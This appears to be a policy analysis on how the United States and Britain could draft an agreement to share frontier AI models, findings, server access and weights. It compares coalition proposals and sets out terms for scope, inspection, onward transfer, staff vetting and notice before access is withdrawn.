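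A joint site is the best of the five options for Britain, because British staff would work on the model itself. American and British intelligence staff already share a secret site at RAF Menwith Hill in Yorkshire. But they are there on government business, and a commercial laboratory would have to build something similar in or near London for perhaps half its team, secure enough to keep foreign spies from the weights. Washington could also shut out the British staff by marking one component NOFORN, as abruptly as it cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in June. Unless the agreement protected Britain against this, it would be left with an expensive, empty building.

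Leaving London outside the secrecy regime would take Google a good deal of work. The London and California offices would need separate code, computers and meetings for anything secret, and the American side would have to decide whether London could have each new improvement it made. American export law would complicate this further, since it covers software stored in the United States even if someone in London wrote it.

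The most likely result is a mixture in which Google does the secret work in California and keeps London out of it. Google could arrange this without a new agreement between governments, and staff who object to military work would have to compromise least. It is also the worst of the five for Britain, because the country's largest AI laboratory would be working on the second-best version of its own models and AISI could test only what Google was allowed to show it.

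The US government should also be wary of this mixture, because DeepMind's researchers in London would still be free to work on the same problems. If they had a 10% chance each year of independently finding a particular secret method, their chance of finding it within ten years, the default length of a US classification, would be about 65%. If they found it, DeepMind could probably publish it lawfully, and the US government would have to pressure Google or ask Britain to stop publication.

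## Drafting an agreement made for AI

Google could keep its London staff away from secret work without any new agreement, but that would serve neither government well. The alternative is an agreement written specifically for AI, which no government is known to have drafted. Researchers have proposed several ways for allies to work together on frontier AI, but they disagree even about whether the United States should be a member.

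### Proposals with and without the United States

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes the smallest coalition. In the first of its three circles of cooperation, the United States and Britain would work out the worst things an enemy could do with advanced AI and prepare countermeasures. This work would go well beyond testing commercial products. Staff would probably have to train some models specifically to do harm, using secret data that companies never see, because that may be the best way to recognise an enemy doing the same.

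The second circle would include countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, along with the wider group of AI safety institutes. China could join the suppliers' group if it set up its own institute. The widest circle would share scientific findings with almost everyone.

Zelikow and colleagues think that extending the first circle to the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", because that partnership grew out of the needs of signals intelligence. They would build on the existing US–UK testing work and judge each further ally separately. They also favour leaving the British and American civilian institutes, now called AISI and CAISI, in charge, partly because rules such as ITAR hinder work between countries. Since they wrote, President Trump has rescinded the Biden memorandum that made the American institute a hub for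 this work. The director of the NSA now decides which models are covered frontier models, so the counterpart of Britain's civilian testers might in practice be an intelligence agency.

Belfield (2024) explores a much larger project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and the companies would carry out the biggest training runs together at heavily secured sites. They would agree on and run a pilot, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Allies would join largely to get access to advanced chips.

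Belfield's case depends on the cost of training. He expected that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's did, and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Few companies could pay for that on their own. He accepts that his case weakens if developers find much more efficient methods, and that institutions like this may take years or decades to build.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together, without the United States. Bridge powers are countries with good researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool all three at a few core sites, divide the costs and probably license the resulting models to members. The paper, whose lead drafter works at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative,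 argues that these countries will otherwise either depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind. It warned, seven months before the June order against Anthropic, that frontier states could restrict service or withhold their best models.

Matching American computing power would be difficult. The paper estimates that the G7 countries without the United States have the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips for AI, against 1,079,000 in the United States. It projects that a leading cluster of chips will cost about $21 billion in 2028. The EU computing commitments it counts on come to a little over €20 billion, roughly enough for one. Abecassis and colleagues answer that DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and that the partnership would be useful even if it never led.

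A more awkward problem is that the paper assumes, in a note, that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. The US government could therefore obstruct a project intended to reduce its power over the members. The paper's most encouraging figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to leave.

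| Proposal | Members | What they would share | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and colleagues | The US and UK first, then selected allies | Threat assessments and countermeasures | Governments, through a joint body, while companies keep their models |
| Belfield | The US, allies and companies | The largest training runs | A partnership led by the US |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers without the US or China | Computers, researchers, data and the finished models | The member states, through managers they appoint |

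### The American case for sharing, and against it

The need to keep and recruit staff is probably the best reason for the United States to share. Zelikow and colleagues think enough of the companies' multinational staff would have to believe their work made many countries safer, not just one. A secret project only for Americans would lose some of these people at the start and might struggle to replace them.

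Allies also help with defence. Their testers find flaws in software that Americans use too, and their intelligence services have data that would make tests of hostile AI more realistic. In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues thought Britain might be ahead of the United States in the most sensitive evaluations.

An agreement could exclude model weights and training methods and still be worth having. The most obvious argument against sharing, that it would give spies more places to steal from, applies mainly to these.

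The argument about leverage is harder to answer. Abecassis and colleagues list what a frontier state could do to countries that depend on it, including copying their data, cutting off service and demanding worse terms of trade. An American negotiator might see these powers as advantages and ask why the United States should give them up by treaty.

One answer is that leverage from any single model doesn't last. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models are three months behind the best closed ones in some abilities and more than six months behind overall. They also expect security agencies to discourage the release of powerful open models, which would widen the gap and make American leverage last longer. Even so, Washington can't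 use this leverage often, because cutting off an ally gives that ally a reason to find another supplier.

Allies also want different things. An ally inside a joint project could object to how the United States used the results, as Britain reportedly did when it stopped sharing intelligence on boats in the Caribbean. The Oxford proposal treats such disagreements as a strength, because members with different interests would find it harder to agree to keep a technology from everyone else. Washington would be more likely to see them as a foreign veto. Better drafting won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about who should control advanced AI.

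On balance, the United States has good reason to share findings and server access with a few close allies. The case for sharing weights is much weaker and would have to rest on a particular need that server access couldn't meet.

### Did American restrictions make allies build their own?

Supporters of sharing often add that allies with reliable access would have less reason to build rival models. The events of 2026 seem to support this argument only if one ignores their dates.

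The British plan closest to a national frontier model comes from a British company, Cosine. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model called Lumen Sovereign, trained on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Her report appeared on 8 June, the same day as Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) and four days before the commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic.

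Allies had also begun to cooperate without the United States. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). On 25 May the AI Security Institute announced an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. The EU's computing commitments are older, since Abecassis and colleagues were already counting them in November 2025.

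The June order changed the argument in Britain. In July a House of Commons committee warned that the country might not be able to rely even on allies for access to technology. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a briefing to MPs the day before. The briefing proposed a consortium with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, and cited the restrictions on Anthropic as a reason for concern.

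The funding changed less. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan that followed the committee's warning and included £750 million for a supercomputer and chips. The same total had been announced on 8 June, so most of the money was probably not new. Ministers also had other motives, since the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the chip plans to jobs and rebuilding British industry, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026).

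Koopman (2026) reports in *'Resilience or reliance'* that by September technology executives were asking the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, for more than £20 billion. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) offered an extra £60 million for the government's Sovereign AI Fund and £120 million for AISI. The package was supposed to reduce dependence on other countries, yet its new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

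On 2 December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that Arondite got £3.1 million for AI that works in difficult frontline conditions, and Doubleword got £2 million to make models cheaper to run. For comparison, the Oxford blueprint projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026.

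The restrictions explain much of the change in how British politicians talk about American AI, but only a small part of what Britain is spending. Worry about depending on the United States may have shaped the earlier plans too. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) calls European scepticism of that dependence "neither irrational nor hostile" and attributes it to an imbalance that has built up over time. If that's right, allies would keep their own projects even with a sharing agreement, but they might spend less on copying American models and more on what the United States lacks.

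### Scope, and how to keep it current

If the United States and Britain started alone and let other allies join later, they would first have to decide which models the agreement covers. They could define these by the amount of computing used to train them, by what they can do, or by name.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. Belfield points out that governments can know about it before a training run, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. But a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. A test of a model's abilities would measure more directly what governments worry about. The American test is secret, though, and unless Britain could see it, the United States alone would decide what the agreement covered.

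A list of model names is clear but soon out of date. The last amendment to the Mutual Defence Agreement took almost seven months, and Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in less time than that.

The best solution is probably to set the purposes in the main text, such as testing models and defending against attacks, and to list the models in an annex that officials can change by exchanging letters. The default for new models matters more than the list. If a model were added only when both governments agreed, the United States could keep newer models out of the agreement simply by delaying. If a successor to a listed model were added automatically unless a government objected within, say, 14 days, the United States could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly. UKUSA has a similar rule for codebreaking methods.

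### Forms of sharing

The agreement could promise the same access to every model or vary access by risk. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends shared tiers of access, with outside testers getting only the access they need, for a limited time. It also warns against letting security concerns block tests that matter for safety.

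For allies, that might mean a right to receive test findings within ten days, and server access for named staff, which the governments would renew every six months. Model weights might be shared only case by case, and training methods would need a separate agreement. Britain would provide its own test results in return, and could fairly ask the United States to meet an equal deadline.

This would leave Britain dependent on American servers, which the Oxford blueprint warns against. But the United States can easily extend server access after a year, and it can never be sure of getting weights back once it has shared them. Starting with the lower tiers gives both governments experience before they argue about the highest.

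The harmful models that Zelikow and colleagues expect testers to build need stricter treatment than any of these. It would be safer to keep each one at a single site and bring British and American staff there than to give each country a copy. The 2024 testing memorandum provided for exchanges of expert staff, though not for work this dangerous.

### Security and inspection

Both governments need to know what "secure enough" means before either builds anything. RAND outlines four ways to run a security standard: a government can enforce it on developers of high-risk models, a government can require it of developers that want to sell to federal agencies, an industry body can certify its members, or companies can regulate themselves with more government help.

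Certification by an industry body might be enough for ordinary commercial models, but an American official would be unlikely to send secret weights to a British site on that basis. Enforcing a standard on all developers would probably need new laws in both countries. Approving suppliers looks more practical, because each government can write the standard into its own contracts. If the two governments approved sites jointly, a company would have to satisfy only one set of inspectors.

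Inspection is more sensitive. General security agreements already allow visits by experts, but an American team inspecting a British intelligence building could learn what its staff were working on. Britain would prefer to inspect its own sites and send a certificate, but the United States would want to inspect them itself because British officials have an interest in passing their own buildings.

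Technology might narrow the gap. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If this worked reliably, the Americans could check that nobody was using a British site to train a secret copy, without reading British questions. Until then, the most likely compromise is a joint team with a few agreed members from each country.

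### Onward transfer

The usual rule, that Britain asks permission before passing anything on, is the safest for the United States. But after the December cryptography disclosure, it kept British officials from telling hospitals which algorithms to replace.

The agreement could give some permissions in advance. For example, it could let Britain warn named operators of hospitals, banks and power stations after 72 hours unless the United States objected. The warning would include what to fix but not how to exploit it. The same rule could cover warnings to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Sharing weights, methods or the details of attacks would still need written consent.

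Rules for a model's answers are harder to draft. If the United States controlled everything a model helped to write, a British official would need permission to circulate a memo written with its help. If it controlled none of it, Britain could use the answers to train a copy of the model. A simple rule would be that ordinary work belongs to the user, but training another model on the answers requires consent.

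Even this rule would let a British researcher ask the American model to write better code for training a British one, because the code is ordinary work. The British project might gain more from that code than from thousands of saved answers. Washington would probably want to exclude AI research from the permitted uses. Britain could accept that for a secret model, provided it could still use commercial models for AI research.

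### Companies and staff

Governments can't sign on behalf of Google or Anthropic. Zelikow and colleagues think the Defense Production Act gives the president enough authority to set up a partnership and make companies take part, but they advise against relying on compulsion. Britain would mostly have to use contracts.

If British testers see secrets from three competing laboratories, each laboratory will want to be sure that its secrets don't reach the other two. Zelikow and colleagues propose a joint body that protects each company's secrets and operates independently of regulators. They also want to stop companies from using special government support to gain an unfair advantage. For an allied developer such as DeepMind, the agreement could include a dated guide to the company's existing methods, similar to the one for Urenco.

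The drafters could define eligible staff by citizenship, employer or clearance. The commerce secretary used citizenship in his letter of 12 June and employer in his letter of 26 June. Clearance would suit a London laboratory best. In the hypothetical team of 100 that might work on Meridian, only 56 people would be eligible under a US–UK citizenship rule. If each government accepted the other's vetting regardless of citizenship, all 100 could apply for clearance, although recent arrivals in Britain might not have lived there long enough to get it.

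American officials could object that Britain also cleared Klaus Fuchs, though a citizenship rule would have let him in too, because he had become a British citizen before he went to Los Alamos. A reasonable compromise would be to accept British vetting up to Secret and let the United States object to particular people if it gives reasons.

### Notice before access is withdrawn

The United States will want to keep the power to cut off access as fast as it did in June, because officials can't consult for three months while a hacker uses a stolen account. But Britain will want enough time to move a hospital or an agency to another system.

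The agreement could set separate rules for emergencies. Either government could suspend access immediately for a security reason, but would have to explain why to cleared officials on the other side within two days. The suspension would end after 14 days unless the president or prime minister renewed it. A government would have to give six months' notice to suspend access for any other reason, including a change of policy. Under these rules, the June restrictions on British users would have ended on 26 June unless President Trump had renewed them. The agreement could also keep an older model available during a suspension, as Anthropic did in June.

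A promise from the State Department wouldn't be enough, because the June letter came from the Commerce Department. The United States would have to put a matching exception in its export regulations and make clear that a private letter to a company can't override the exception outside an emergency.

The promise should cover computers as well as models. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing but controls only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software. One of the researchers, Amro Awad, warned that servers in British data centres could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. Otherwise, the United States could keep its promise about a model while American companies shut down the computers running it.

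Britain would have little remedy if Washington broke the promise. One possibility, based on the SILEX agreement's rule on paying fair market value, is to make a government that withdraws access early pay for the disruption. The money wouldn't restore a hospital's service that week, but having to pay might make officials think harder before withdrawing access.

### Duration and approval

A short agreement suits a technology that changes every few months, but Britain wouldn't build an expensive secure building for an arrangement that might end in three years. The two governments could sign a ten-year main agreement and review its annexes every six months. Duties to protect secrets would have to continue after the agreement ends, as they do under the SILEX agreement, but the duty for each item should end once something equivalent is public. Otherwise British companies could be the only ones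 unable to use a publicly known method.

The drafters can choose among several legal forms:

| Form | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Officials can sign it quickly and change it easily | Either government can ignore it |
| Executive agreement | It binds both governments and needs no Senate vote | A later US statute can override it |
| Agreement backed by an act of Congress | It can change export and secrecy law as well | Congress may be slow or add conditions |
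| Treaty | It carries the most political weight | It needs two-thirds of the Senate |

Biden's memorandum on AI lasted less than two years, so Britain shouldn't accept an agreement that rests on presidential policy alone. But waiting for Congress could leave Britain with no agreement for just as long. The governments could start with an executive agreement covering findings and server access, which officials can mostly provide under their existing powers. They could ask Congress to approve sharing weights later. If Congress passed an AI secrecy law first, even the executive agreement would need an exception to that law.

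The British government normally has to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. MPs would want to know the cost, the notice period and what Britain had promised in return, none of which needs to be secret. Both governments could publish the main agreement and show the classified annexes to the committees that already oversee their intelligence agencies.
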